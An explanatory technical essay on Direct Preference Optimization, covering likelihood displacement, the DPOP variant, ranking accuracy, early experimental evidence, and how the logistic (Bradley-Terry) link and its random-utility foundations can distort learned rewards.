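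For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity). It is calculated by summing the model's hidden vectors over each response, then taking the inner product of the two sums and subtracting the squared length of the preferred response's sum. To test the score, they trained models separately on subsets of 512 pairs from public preference datasets, chosen at five levels of the score. The subsets ranked in the same order by score as by displacement, and on the lowest-scoring pairs the preferred responses gained probability. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement. Pal and colleagues had proposed edit distance as the explanation earlier in 2024.

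The experiment with the clearest practical consequences used DPO solely to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts. The team had each model write two responses to each prompt and marked refusals as better than compliance. Both models already refused often, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and a separate reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

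Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Razin and colleagues do not claim that DPO always behaves like this, and point out that it has worked well for general instruction following. Displacement still seems common. Lambert shows a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widens while the chosen response's log-probability drifts down. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both chosen and rejected responses also lost probability on test data.

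None of this depends on the logistic link. The theory in *Unintentional Unalignment* covers any suitable convex loss on the difference between the two log-probabilities, and the experiments gave similar results with IPO, which has no link. Replacing the logistic function with a more accurate model of the raters would not fix the problem.

### DPOP

Pal and colleagues proposed a repair called DPO-Positive, or DPOP. Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, include it in a comparison of DPO's many variants. DPOP subtracts a penalty inside the logistic function whenever the winner becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy:

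L_DPOP = −E[log σ(m_θ − βα max(0, log[π_ref(y_w|x) / π_θ(y_w|x)]))],

where α sets the strength of the penalty, with values from 5 to 500.

In the comparison above, the penalty is zero for Policy 1, so its loss stays at 0.513. Under Policy 2, the winner's log-probability has fallen by 3. With α = 5, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 × 3 = 1.5, which lowers the margin from 0.7 to −0.8 and raises the loss from 0.403 to 1.171. DPOP therefore gives Policy 1 the lower loss, reversing DPO's ranking. While the penalty applies, the gradient also pushes the winner's log-probability up 1 + α times as hard as it pushes the loser's down, which is six times as hard in this case.

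However, when DPOP's penalty is active, the number inside σ is no longer a difference between two implied rewards, so σ no longer gives the model's probability of the label. DPOP also resists decreases in probability that should happen, such as B's in the three-response example.

Razin and colleagues tested a related fix that adds an ordinary fine-tuning term to reward the model for producing the preferred response. This also prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusal rates further. That seems a fair reason to examine the preference pairs before changing the loss, at least when many of them contain two nearly equivalent answers.

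(A newer method has the same abbreviation. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) keeps the pairwise loss and adds a penalty on a response that the model generated, so it acts on the responses outside the pair.)

### A low loss and a wrong ranking

The DPO loss rewards the policy for increasing the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. A policy can therefore achieve a low loss and still give the rejected response a higher probability, if the reference policy strongly favoured that response.

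Suppose the reference policy gives the winner a log-probability of −60 and the loser −50, and training continues until the winner's log-ratio is 8 higher than the loser's. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.8 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.371. The implied rewards are in the right order, but the policy still gives the loser a log-probability 2 higher, which makes it about seven times as likely as the winner.

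Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, turned this into an exact condition. If the loser leads by c in log-probability under the reference policy, the trained policy ranks the pair correctly only when its loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.313 for a lead of 10 and to 0.0067 for a lead of 50. By the time the loss reaches 0.0067, the weight on the pair is below 0.01, so progress is slow.

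They then measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the other. Most of the open models they tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one of these, AlpacaFarm, the DPO-trained models Zephyr-7B and Tülu-2-7B both scored 42%, or 54% and 53% after an adjustment for response length. The team also calculated what perfect optimisation would have achieved, using the raters' vote shares, and got a median of 99% for both models across a range of β. (Where the vote was unanimous, the calculation treats the preference as almost certain, which probably makes this ideal too generous.)

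Chen and colleagues ran DPO on three models of up to 7 billion parameters, using Anthropic's dialogue data. In the run they describe in most detail, on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss fell steadily. But when the held-out loss was at its lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement came from widening the margin on pairs that were already in the right order.

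Even perfect optimisation can leave a pair in the wrong order, and sometimes that order is correct under the KL-penalised objective. In the A, B and C example with β = 10, the KL penalty is strong enough to preserve the reference policy's ranking, so the best policy still makes A about twice as likely as C. Length also affects the order, because a long response has a low probability however good it is.

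For these reasons, a low ranking accuracy doesn't prove that a model writes badly, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They compared it with the *win rate*, the share of cases in which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline response. The two rose together early in training, but once the policy had moved far enough from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

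Later in 2024, Razin and colleagues distinguished this failure from displacement. In their experiments, the preferred response often remained more probable than the rejected one while both lost probability, so a policy can rank a pair correctly and still answer with something else. Chen and colleagues had suggested two remedies, using stronger reference models and training on new responses sampled from the policy itself. The second has some support from practice. Lambert reports that the team behind Tülu 3, a later open model, found it useful to include responses from the model they were tuning.

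### The experiments of 2023

Because training can go wrong in these ways, the early evidence for DPO has to come from the trained models' outputs. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks.

In the first experiment, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the team could measure the reward each method achieved at a given KL divergence. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six pairs from each set. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO gave the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores.

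In this experiment, the continuation with the higher score was always labelled the winner, whereas the Bradley-Terry model gives the lower-scoring one some chance of winning. DPO's strongest result in the paper therefore came from data that violated its assumption. This is some reassurance about how DPO copes with a wrong link, but the experiment measured only the trade-off between reward and divergence over the training runs, not whether DPO recovered the right reward differences.

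The second task was to summarise Reddit posts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries and chose DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. When human judges compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method was trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

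The team trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses beat the preferred responses in the dataset. It did about as well as sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The experiment did not provide a meaningful comparison with PPO, because the available PPO model did no better than the untuned one under any prompt the team tried.

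These results are good evidence for DPO as a simple alternative to the PPO implementations of the time, but much weaker evidence about how it compares with reinforcement learning done by a well-resourced team on a large model. Using GPT-4 as the judge also adds some uncertainty. In the human study of DPO's summaries, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time, depending on its prompt, and people agreed with each other 65% of the time.

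### Where developers use DPO now

Lambert, who helped develop the Tülu and Olmo models, surveys recent use in his lecture. His examples are all open-weight models from the second half of 2025.

| Model | Date | Role of DPO, according to Lambert |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | July 2025 | Training on reasoning traces after supervised fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | The same |
| LFM2 (Liquid AI) | November 2025 | A length-normalised version, before a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable problems |
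| Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA) | December 2025 | Combined with a second preference loss in a single stage, on data scored by a reward model |

Overall, he thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. He thinks it helps most in recipes that draw training data from many teacher models, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources to use other methods with higher peak performance. His opinion is informed, but these companies publish little of their training recipes, so it is weaker evidence than his account of Olmo.

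The source of the labels has also changed. Lambert says that most modern DPO uses preferences from a strong language model. Olmo 3 drew on an approach called delta learning, which relies on the gap in quality between the two responses. For example, the chosen response might come from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. If the label depends only on which model wrote each response, no rater has made a choice, so there are no choice probabilities for the logistic link to describe. The loss still computes a margin and a weight for each pair in the same way.

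## What the logistic link assumes about choices

The reward difference that DPO infers from a vote share depends on the assumed link, so the logistic link needs justification. The usual justification is what economists call *random utility* theory. It assumes that each response has a fixed reward, which people perceive with random error. The distribution of that error determines the link.

### Noisy impressions and the probit link

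The idea dates from 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone tried to explain in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* why people who compare the same two things repeatedly don't always give the same answer. One of his examples was judging samples of handwriting. He proposed that each sample produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment.

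In terms of rewards, the impression of response A is r_A + ε_A, where ε_A is random noise. A person chooses A over B when r_A + ε_A > r_B + ε_B, which is the same as ε_B − ε_A < r_A − r_B. Therefore

P(A preferred to B) = F(r_A − r_B),

where F(u) is the probability that the noise difference ε_B − ε_A is below u. This distribution function is the link. A different kind of noise gives a different link, which is how Kallus interprets the unknown link in his version of preference optimisation.

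Thurstone used normal (Gaussian) noise. The difference between two jointly normal errors is also normal, so the link is the cumulative normal curve, or probit link. His law also allows some items to be noisier than others:

r_A − r_B = z √(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B).

Here z is the point at which the standard cumulative normal curve equals the share of choices that went to A, s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two errors, and ρ is their correlation. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the errors.

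The same reward difference can produce very different choice shares. Suppose A's reward is higher than B's by 1. If both errors have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent, people choose A 76% of the time. If B is harder to judge and its error has a standard deviation of 3, the share falls to 62%. If both standard deviations are 1 but the errors have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because the rater's mood affects both impressions, the share is 99%.

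Thurstone recognised that a separate correlation for every pair would leave more unknowns than observations, so he described five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. Case V, the most restrictive, assumes that every item has the same amount of noise, and he recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling". He expected a version with moderate differences in noise to be more useful. The Bradley-Terry model resembles Case V with a different noise distribution.

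### Gumbel noise and the logistic link

Independent noise from the *Gumbel* distribution gives the logistic link. This distribution, also called the double exponential, has P(ε < x) = exp(−e^−x), where ε is the noise. It is a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail, known mainly as a limiting distribution for the largest of many random values. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) gives a short proof of this result, treating the comparison as a race.

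Let T be the waiting time for an event that happens at random at an average rate of 1. Then −log T has a Gumbel distribution, so the impression of A can be written as

r_A − log T_A = −log(T_A / e^(r_A)).

The better impression belongs to the response with the smaller value of T/e^r. Dividing the waiting time by e^r gives the waiting time for an event with rate e^r. The rater's choice is therefore a race between two random events with rates e^(r_A) and e^(r_B), and the probability that A's event happens first is its share of the total rate:

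P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B).

With more than two options the same argument gives e^(r_A) divided by the sum of e^r over all of them.

The noise also sets the unit of reward. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors has a standard deviation of 1.81, so a reward difference of 1 is about half a standard deviation of noise.

Pairwise choices can't show that the noise is Gumbel. Yellott proved that some other distributions, which he called "not at all appealing", also have logistic differences. The Gumbel distribution becomes the only possibility when people choose from three or more options, provided the noise terms are independent and identically distributed. Yellott credits the economist Daniel McFadden with an earlier, independent uniqueness proof under an extra technical condition. That proof appeared in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative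 Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper formally published in 1974.

McFadden also interpreted the noise differently. In *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, people choose the home whose attributes suit them best, and the random term covers attributes that the analyst doesn't observe. On this view, a person who faced exactly the same choice again would make the same decision, whereas Thurstone's observer might not. Both accounts lead to the same formula, and a preference dataset with one label per pair can't distinguish them.

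### Log-odds add along a chain

Under the logistic link, the log-odds of a choice equal the reward difference, and reward differences add:

r_A − r_C = (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C).

The log-odds of A over C are therefore the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C, so the odds multiply. If people prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 1 and B to C at 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Only logistic curves give this rule, though they can be steeper or flatter overall.

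The rule can also be written without logarithms:

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C).

In the example, both sides equal 0.071. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, call this Luce's product rule and explain it in terms of cycles. People may sometimes choose A over B, B over C and C over A, but they must be equally likely to make the three opposite choices. If every pair has been compared and every share is strictly between 0 and 1, the rule holds for all triples exactly when Bradley-Terry scores exist. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, use triangle-curl to measure departures from the rule.

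Under the probit link, the z values add instead. For mild preferences, the two rules make nearly the same predictions.

| A over B, and B over C | A over C, logistic | A over C, probit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% |
| 75% | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 99.95% |

In the last row, the logistic link gives odds of 361 to 1 and the probit link about 2,000 to 1.

The choice of curve therefore does more than set the units of reward. We could stretch the reward scale to make the logistic curve fit one comparison, but the stretched rewards would also have to fit the other comparisons. Thurstone similarly defined his scale so that the noise for an item would be normal, then observed that one could test this definition by checking whether the same spacing worked for other items.

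If log-odds don't add, the link may not be logistic, or no strictly increasing link may fit the choices. Log-odds don't add for raters who follow the probit link, even though every response has a single consistent reward. No strictly increasing link fits raters who prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 75% of the time. All three reward differences would have to be the same positive number, but the difference between A and C would also have to be the sum of the other two.

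### Luce's choice axiom and near-duplicate options

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula, without mentioning noise, from a condition on how people choose from menus of different sizes. Under his *choice axiom*, the probability of choosing tea from a full drinks menu equals the probability of choosing tea from the hot drinks alone, multiplied by the probability that the choice from the full menu is a hot drink.

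If no option has zero probability, the axiom holds exactly when each option has a positive strength v and people choose it with probability v divided by the sum of the strengths of all the options on offer. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952. The odds between two options therefore can't depend on what else is available, a property known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

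*Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation*, part of the manual for the statistics package Stata, illustrates the property with commuters who prefer driving to walking by 2 to 1. A bus service then starts and attracts 25% of them. If the property holds, the odds of driving over walking stay at 2 to 1, so 50% drive and 25% walk.

Suppose the bus company adds a second bus, identical except for its colour. The strengths are now 2 for driving and 1 each for walking, the old bus and the new bus, so Luce's rule gives shares of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. The buses' combined share rises from 25% to 40%. It seems much more likely that the two buses would split the original 25%, but then the odds of driving over taking the old bus would rise from 2:1 to 4:1, which would violate the axiom.

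The axiom fails because it implicitly treats the noise on the two buses as independent, but a commuter who dislikes crowded buses will dislike both. McFadden found the same problem in choices between similar homes, and proposed a model with a similarity index a between 0 and 1. When a = 0, the model is the standard logistic one. As a approaches 1, options that are equally good and almost identical count as one.

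Duplicates don't distort the choice probabilities if every option has the same number of them. Yellott imagines someone offered coffee, tea or milk, then offered k identical cups of each. It seems reasonable that the total probability of choosing coffee shouldn't change. Yellott proved that if the noise on every cup is independent and of the same kind, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. The largest of k Gumbel noise terms has the same distribution as one of them, shifted up by log k, and the shift is the same for all three drinks. With independent normal noise, the favourite drink would be chosen more often as k grew.

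DPO usually trains on pairs, and Luce's axiom doesn't restrict such data because a pair contains no smaller menu that offers a choice. Near-duplicates still cause a problem because the noise they share also changes pairwise choices. In McFadden's model, the log-odds between two similar options are their reward difference divided by 1 − a.

Suppose a response has a typo, a corrected copy has a reward higher by 0.1, and an unrelated response has the same reward as the original. Raters choose the corrected copy over the unrelated response 52.5% of the time, and split evenly between the unrelated response and the original. Under the logistic link, log-odds add, so raters should also choose the corrected copy over the original 52.5% of the time. But if the two copies have a similarity of 0.95, the log-odds of choosing the corrected one are 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2, and raters choose it 88% of the time,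 because the typo is almost the only difference between the copies.

### Four claims in one formula

Applying the Bradley-Terry model to a preference dataset involves four separate claims:

- each response to a prompt has one score, and raters more often choose the response with the higher score;
- the choice depends on nothing but the difference between the two scores;
- the noise is the same for every pair, prompt and person;
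- the curve that turns score differences into probabilities is logistic.

A model with a logistic link gives each option a single score. Suppose someone wants a cheap, large flat with a short commute. Flat A ranks first on price, second on size and third on commute. Flat B ranks first on size, second on commute and third on price. Flat C ranks first on commute, second on price and third on size. If the person compares two flats at a time and picks the one that is better on two of the three features, they choose B over A, C over B and A over C. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle, whatever the link or the level of noise.

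The logistic link assumes that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two options' rewards. A wine taster who favours the first glass poured violates this assumption. Each wine can still have a fixed score, but the choice also depends on the order, so the first of two equally good wines wins more than half the time. The usual remedy is to randomise the order, which works only partly. Suppose coming first is worth 1 unit of reward, and one wine is better than the other by 1 unit. Under the logistic link, the better wine wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, an average of 69%, compared with 73% for an unbiased taster. Randomising gives neither wine an advantage from order on average, but the average of the two shifted logistic curves is flatter and not exactly logistic.

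**The logistic link assumes the same noise in every comparison.** A tea taster with a cold makes more mistakes than a healthy one, even if both would rank the teas identically when well. Noise can also vary between prompts, because two answers to a sum are easier to compare than two poems, and between pairs of answers, as the two copies in the typo example show. Thurstone returned to unequal noise in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, which describes a criterion for deciding whether a set of data requires it or can be modelled with the equal noise of Case V.

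Pooling different people's judgments adds a further difficulty. Thurstone thought it was safe to assume normal noise for a group only if the group was not split by prejudices about particular features of the items.

*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) describes a family of links, due to Stern, for games won by the first player to reach s points. The better player wins each point with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula, and the link gives the probability of winning the game. The link is logistic when s = 1 but not when s is larger, even though the players' Bradley-Terry scores and the randomness of each point are unchanged.

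Suppose points follow the Bradley-Terry model, and A wins 75% of points against B while B wins 75% against C. A then wins 90% of points against C. In a game to three points, A beats B 89.6% of the time, and B beats C equally often. Adding the log-odds of these two results predicts that A beats C at 75 to 1, but the true odds are 116 to 1. The same arithmetic applies when five independent raters vote and the majority decides the label, so the majority labels do not follow the Bradley-Terry model even if each rater does.

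Each of these claims can be false independently of the others, so they need different fixes. Methods that learn the link from the data, such as Kallus's, drop only the claim that the curve is logistic. In Kallus's random-utility interpretation, the noise is still independent of the prompt and both responses. A learned curve could therefore correct for majority voting, but it could not represent the preferences between the three flats or be steeper only for near-duplicates.

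### Logistic and probit curves compared

The logistic and probit curves have different scales, so a fair comparison has to rescale one of them. Widening the probit curve by a factor of 1.702 keeps the two within 1 percentage point of each other everywhere.

| Reward difference | Logistic share | Probit share | Logistic odds | Probit odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% | 2.7 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
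| 2 | 88.1% | 88.0% | 7.4 to 1 | 7.3 to 1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.1% | 20 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 148 to 1 | about 600 to 1 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.9999% | about 3,000 to 1 | about 770,000 to 1 |

In the middle, a single pair would need more than 8,000 votes for the 95% margin of error to be as small as the gap in the first row. Luce's own book included a table showing how close the two models' predictions were. Yellott mentions a large set of pairwise data from 1969 that the logistic model, the probit model and a third model all fitted very well.

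The curves differ in the tails, where the probability of an upset falls roughly like e^−u under the logistic link but much faster, roughly like e^(−u²/6), under the widened probit. The logistic link therefore makes upsets between very unequal responses more likely. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, lists a curve based on the Cauchy distribution, whose very heavy tails make such upsets even more likely. If this curve has the same slope as the logistic curve at zero, the worse response wins about 8% of the time at a reward difference of 5.

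Convenience did a lot to make the logistic model popular. McFadden notes that its probabilities have an explicit formula even with several options, and that its log-likelihood is concave when the scores are linear in the parameters, so a computer can find the best fit efficiently. Normal noise instead required numerical integration, which in 1976 was easy for three options, took a lot of computation for four or five, and was impractical for more. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, also attributed the logistic model's appeal to its computational simplicity, but they called its independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a probit model with correlated noise.

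These computational arguments matter little for DPO. With only two options, the probit link takes one evaluation of a standard function, and its log-likelihood is also concave in the reward difference. The logistic link does extend easily to rankings, and theories of how people decide give it some support. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note that logistic choice probabilities follow from the standard drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, and from a model in which attention takes effort. That makes the logistic curve a reasonable default, though the drift-diffusion result gives the same curve for everyone only if people require the same amount of evidence before deciding.

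The choice of curve matters most when the votes are nearly unanimous. A 75% share of the votes implies a reward difference of 1.10 under the logistic link and 1.15 under the rescaled probit. At 99.9%, the difference is 6.9 under the logistic link and 5.3 under the probit.

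## What DPO learns when the link is wrong

If a prompt has two responses, a wrong link changes only the size of the inferred reward difference. With three or more responses, the inferred differences also have to be consistent with one another. A wrong link can then distort their proportions, and in some datasets it puts two responses in the wrong order.

To isolate the effect of the link, suppose that DPO's other requirements are met. Every response has one true reward, the noise is the same in every comparison, the policy is tabular, and each pair that raters compare has unlimited votes. The raters follow the probit link, with the noise in a reward difference scaled to a standard deviation of 1, while DPO assumes the logistic link.

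The standard normal curve is about 1.6 times as steep at zero as the logistic curve, so DPO overstates every reward difference by at least that factor. The factor grows with the size of the difference; if it were constant, the overstatement would be harmless.

### The closest logistic fit

Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Raters choose B over A 84.1% of the time, C over B 84.1% and C over A 97.7%. The log-odds of these choices are 1.668, 1.668 and 3.760. Under the logistic link, the third would equal the sum of the first two, 3.337. It is 0.42 larger, so no set of implied rewards can reproduce all three vote shares, and DPO can only fit them approximately.

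The form of the compromise follows from the loss. If a share p of raters choose y₁ over y₂ and the policy's margin for y₁ is m, the average DPO loss on the pair is

H(p) + KL(p ‖ σ(m)).

Here H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the loss that the raters' own randomness makes unavoidable. The other term is the KL divergence between two forecasts of a single vote, the true one and the policy's:

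KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove the general version of this result, which is that fitting a Bradley-Terry model minimises the average of these divergences, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. This applies directly to DPO with a tabular policy, because such a policy can represent any implied rewards up to a constant for each prompt.

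Write s_i for the implied reward of response i, p_ij for the share of raters who choose i over j, and w_ij for the share of comparisons that involve this pair. Setting the slope of the loss to zero for each response gives the *likelihood equations*:

Σ_j w_ij σ(s_i − s_j) = Σ_j w_ij p_ij, for every response i.

The left side is the share of all comparisons that the policy predicts response i will win, and the right side is the share it actually wins. At the best fit, the two shares are equal for every response, even if the predictions for individual pairs are wrong.

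If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the solution is as follows.

| Pair | True reward difference | Raters' vote share | Log-odds | DPO's margin | DPO's predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | 84.1% | 1.668 | 1.728 | 84.9% |
| C over B | 1 | 84.1% | 1.668 | 1.728 | 84.9% |
| C over A | 2 | 97.7% | 3.760 | 3.456 | 96.9% |

DPO predicts slightly too many wins for C against B and slightly too few against A, and the two errors cancel. Each is 0.8 percentage points, but in log-odds the error is 0.06 for the neighbouring pairs and 0.30 for the pair at the ends, because a near-unanimous vote share barely changes with the margin. For small errors, KL(p ‖ σ(m)) is about half of p(1 − p) times the squared error in log-odds. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.133 for a vote share of 84.1% and 0.022 for one of 97.7%, so an error of a given size in log-odds adds six times as much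 KL divergence on a neighbouring pair as on the pair at the ends.

DPO therefore does not fit the log-odds by ordinary least squares. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that does, as one way to rank language models without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. The formula weights all pairs equally and would give margins of 1.81, 1.81 and 3.62 here, each off by 0.14, a third of 0.42. Both methods recover the true rewards if the raters follow the logistic link, but under another link they estimate different quantities.

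An engineer could not tell from the loss that the link is wrong, because the wrong link adds only 0.0005 to the unavoidable loss, which averages 0.328 over the three pairs.

More data does not remove this error. Pukdee and colleagues tested their result on 16 synthetic items, using a small neural network to fit the scores. They took choice probabilities that followed the Bradley-Terry model, then altered them so that the model no longer held but its best-fitting scores stayed the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07, much as it did on the unaltered data. The average error in the predicted vote shares fell from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 6.9 to 2.8 points on the unaltered data. The experiment shows that the fit approaches the closest Bradley-Terry model rather than the true choice probabilities,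 although the alteration was not specifically a change of link.

In the A, B and C example, this compromise happens to keep the implied rewards evenly spaced, like the true ones, so the policy is optimal for the true rewards at a smaller β than intended. With an intended β of 1 and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best policy would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. DPO gives them 0.06, 0.20 and 0.74, which is the best policy for β = 0.58. Raising β would correct this, but not if the true rewards were unevenly spaced or if raters compared only some of the pairs.

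### The result depends on which pairs raters compare

Now let the true rewards of A, B and C be 0, 1 and 3. The log-odds are 1.668 for B over A, 3.760 for C over B and 6.606 for C over A. If the data contain only two of the three pairs, DPO fits both exactly and infers the missing difference by adding or subtracting the other two.

| Pairs in the data | Inferred gap, B above A | Inferred gap, C above B | Ratio of gaps | Probability of C |
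|---|---|---|---|---|
| (True rewards) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 75% |
| A–B and B–C | 1.668 | 3.760 | 2.25 | 80% |
| All three, equally often | 1.687 | 3.877 | 2.30 | 80% |
| A–B and A–C | 1.668 | 4.938 | 2.96 | 89% |
| A–C and B–C | 2.846 | 3.760 | 1.32 | 61% |

In the last column, the reference probabilities are the same as before, but β is set separately for each row so that the odds of B over A are always correct. This removes the harmless change of scale. C should then have a probability of 75%, but its probability ranges from 61% to 89%, even though the raters, their rewards and their link are the same in every row.

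The pattern comes from the normal curve's thin tails. Upsets between very unequal responses are rare, and DPO infers a very large reward difference from that rarity. It therefore overestimates long gaps that raters judge directly, relative to short ones. When raters compare both B and C only with A, the directly judged gap of 3 is overestimated, and subtraction puts all of the excess into the gap between C and B. When they compare both A and B only with C, the excess goes into the gap between B and A.

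Heavier tails have the opposite effect, making DPO understate large reward gaps relative to small ones. If the raters' link is the standard Cauchy curve, one of the alternatives on McFadden's list, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give log-odds of 1.099 for each one-point gap and 1.754 for the two-point gap, which is 0.44 less than the sum of the other two.

If the logistic link were correct, all these sets of comparisons would lead to the same rewards, given enough votes. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that, when the data follow the model, the estimates approach the true scores under a wide range of comparison designs. The design still affects their precision. The error for a given pair depends on its *effective resistance*, a measure from electrical circuits that is low when many chains of comparisons connect the two items. With the wrong link,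 the values that the estimates approach also depend on which pairs are compared.

When the link is wrong, the reward DPO learns can depend on how the responses were paired as well as on the raters. Two teams could hire the same raters to judge the same responses, collect unlimited votes, and still train different policies because they paired the responses differently.

### A chain that reverses the ranking

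The distortion can also reverse the order of two responses. Suppose a prompt has four responses with true rewards of 0 for B, 2 for C, 3 for A and 3.5 for D. Raters choose A over B 99.87% of the time, C over B 97.7% of the time and D over C 93.3% of the time, and they never compare A with D.

The log-odds are 6.606, 3.760 and 2.637. DPO can fit all three because the compared pairs don't form a loop. It places A 6.606 above B, and D 3.760 + 2.637 = 6.397 above B. D is better than A by 0.5, but DPO ranks A higher by about 0.21.

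The step from B to A covers a true difference of 3, which DPO inflates by a factor of 2.2. The steps from B to C and from C to D cover 2 and 1.5, which DPO inflates by factors of only 1.9 and 1.8. DPO therefore places A, reached by one long step, above D, reached by two shorter ones.

If the reference policy gives each response a probability of 25% and β = 1, the policies are as follows.

| | A | B | C | D |
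|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3.5 |
| DPO's implied reward, with B set to 0 | 6.61 | 0 | 3.76 | 6.40 |
| Best policy for the true rewards | 32.6% | 1.6% | 12.0% | 53.8% |
| DPO's policy | 53.5% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 43.4% |

A smaller β makes the mistake worse. At β = 0.1, the best policy answers with D 99% of the time, while DPO's policy answers with A 89% of the time. Because DPO learns the wrong order, no value of β can make the two policies agree.

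This failure is harder to detect than the earlier compromise because the policy predicts the exact vote share for every pair in the data, so its loss is as low as possible. The error would appear only if someone asked raters to compare A with D. They would choose D 69% of the time, whereas DPO predicts 45%.

The reversal is also fragile, because a few direct comparisons of A with D can undo it. Solving the likelihood equations shows that about one such comparison for every 670 on each of the other pairs ranks the two responses equally, and any more restores the correct order. The near-unanimous vote on A and B constrains the margin between them so weakly that even a few direct comparisons outweigh it.

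The example also depends on large reward differences. With a vote share of 99.87%, only one vote in 741 goes to B, so a realistic number of raters would probably all choose A, and the best margin would then be infinite, which is a different problem. When the differences are smaller, log-odds come much closer to adding up. For equally spaced rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the discrepancy was 0.42. Halving the rewards reduces it to 0.054, and halving them again to 0.007. In general, it shrinks roughly in proportion to the cube of the reward differences.

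Close contests are common in some uses of the Bradley-Terry model. Arena, a public leaderboard, fits Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes between language models. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena's top model won only 58% of the time against the model in 20th place. If a third model lay halfway between these two and the true link were probit, the log-odds for the two smaller gaps would add up to within 0.001 of the log-odds for the whole gap. The 58% is an average over many prompts, though, and two responses to a single prompt can differ far more. A wrong link probably does little harm in datasets where most pairs are close, and much more where the pairs deliberately contrast good responses with very bad ones.

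### What survives a wrong link

If a prompt has only two responses and neither gets all the votes, some margin between them reproduces the vote share exactly. Many preference datasets have one pair per prompt, so a tabular policy would fit them perfectly under any link. Using the wrong link then has the same effect as using a different β for each prompt.

| True reward difference | Raters' vote share | DPO's margin | β at which DPO's policy would be optimal, if training uses β = 0.1 |
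|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 0.807 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 1.668 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 3.760 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 6.606 | 0.045 |

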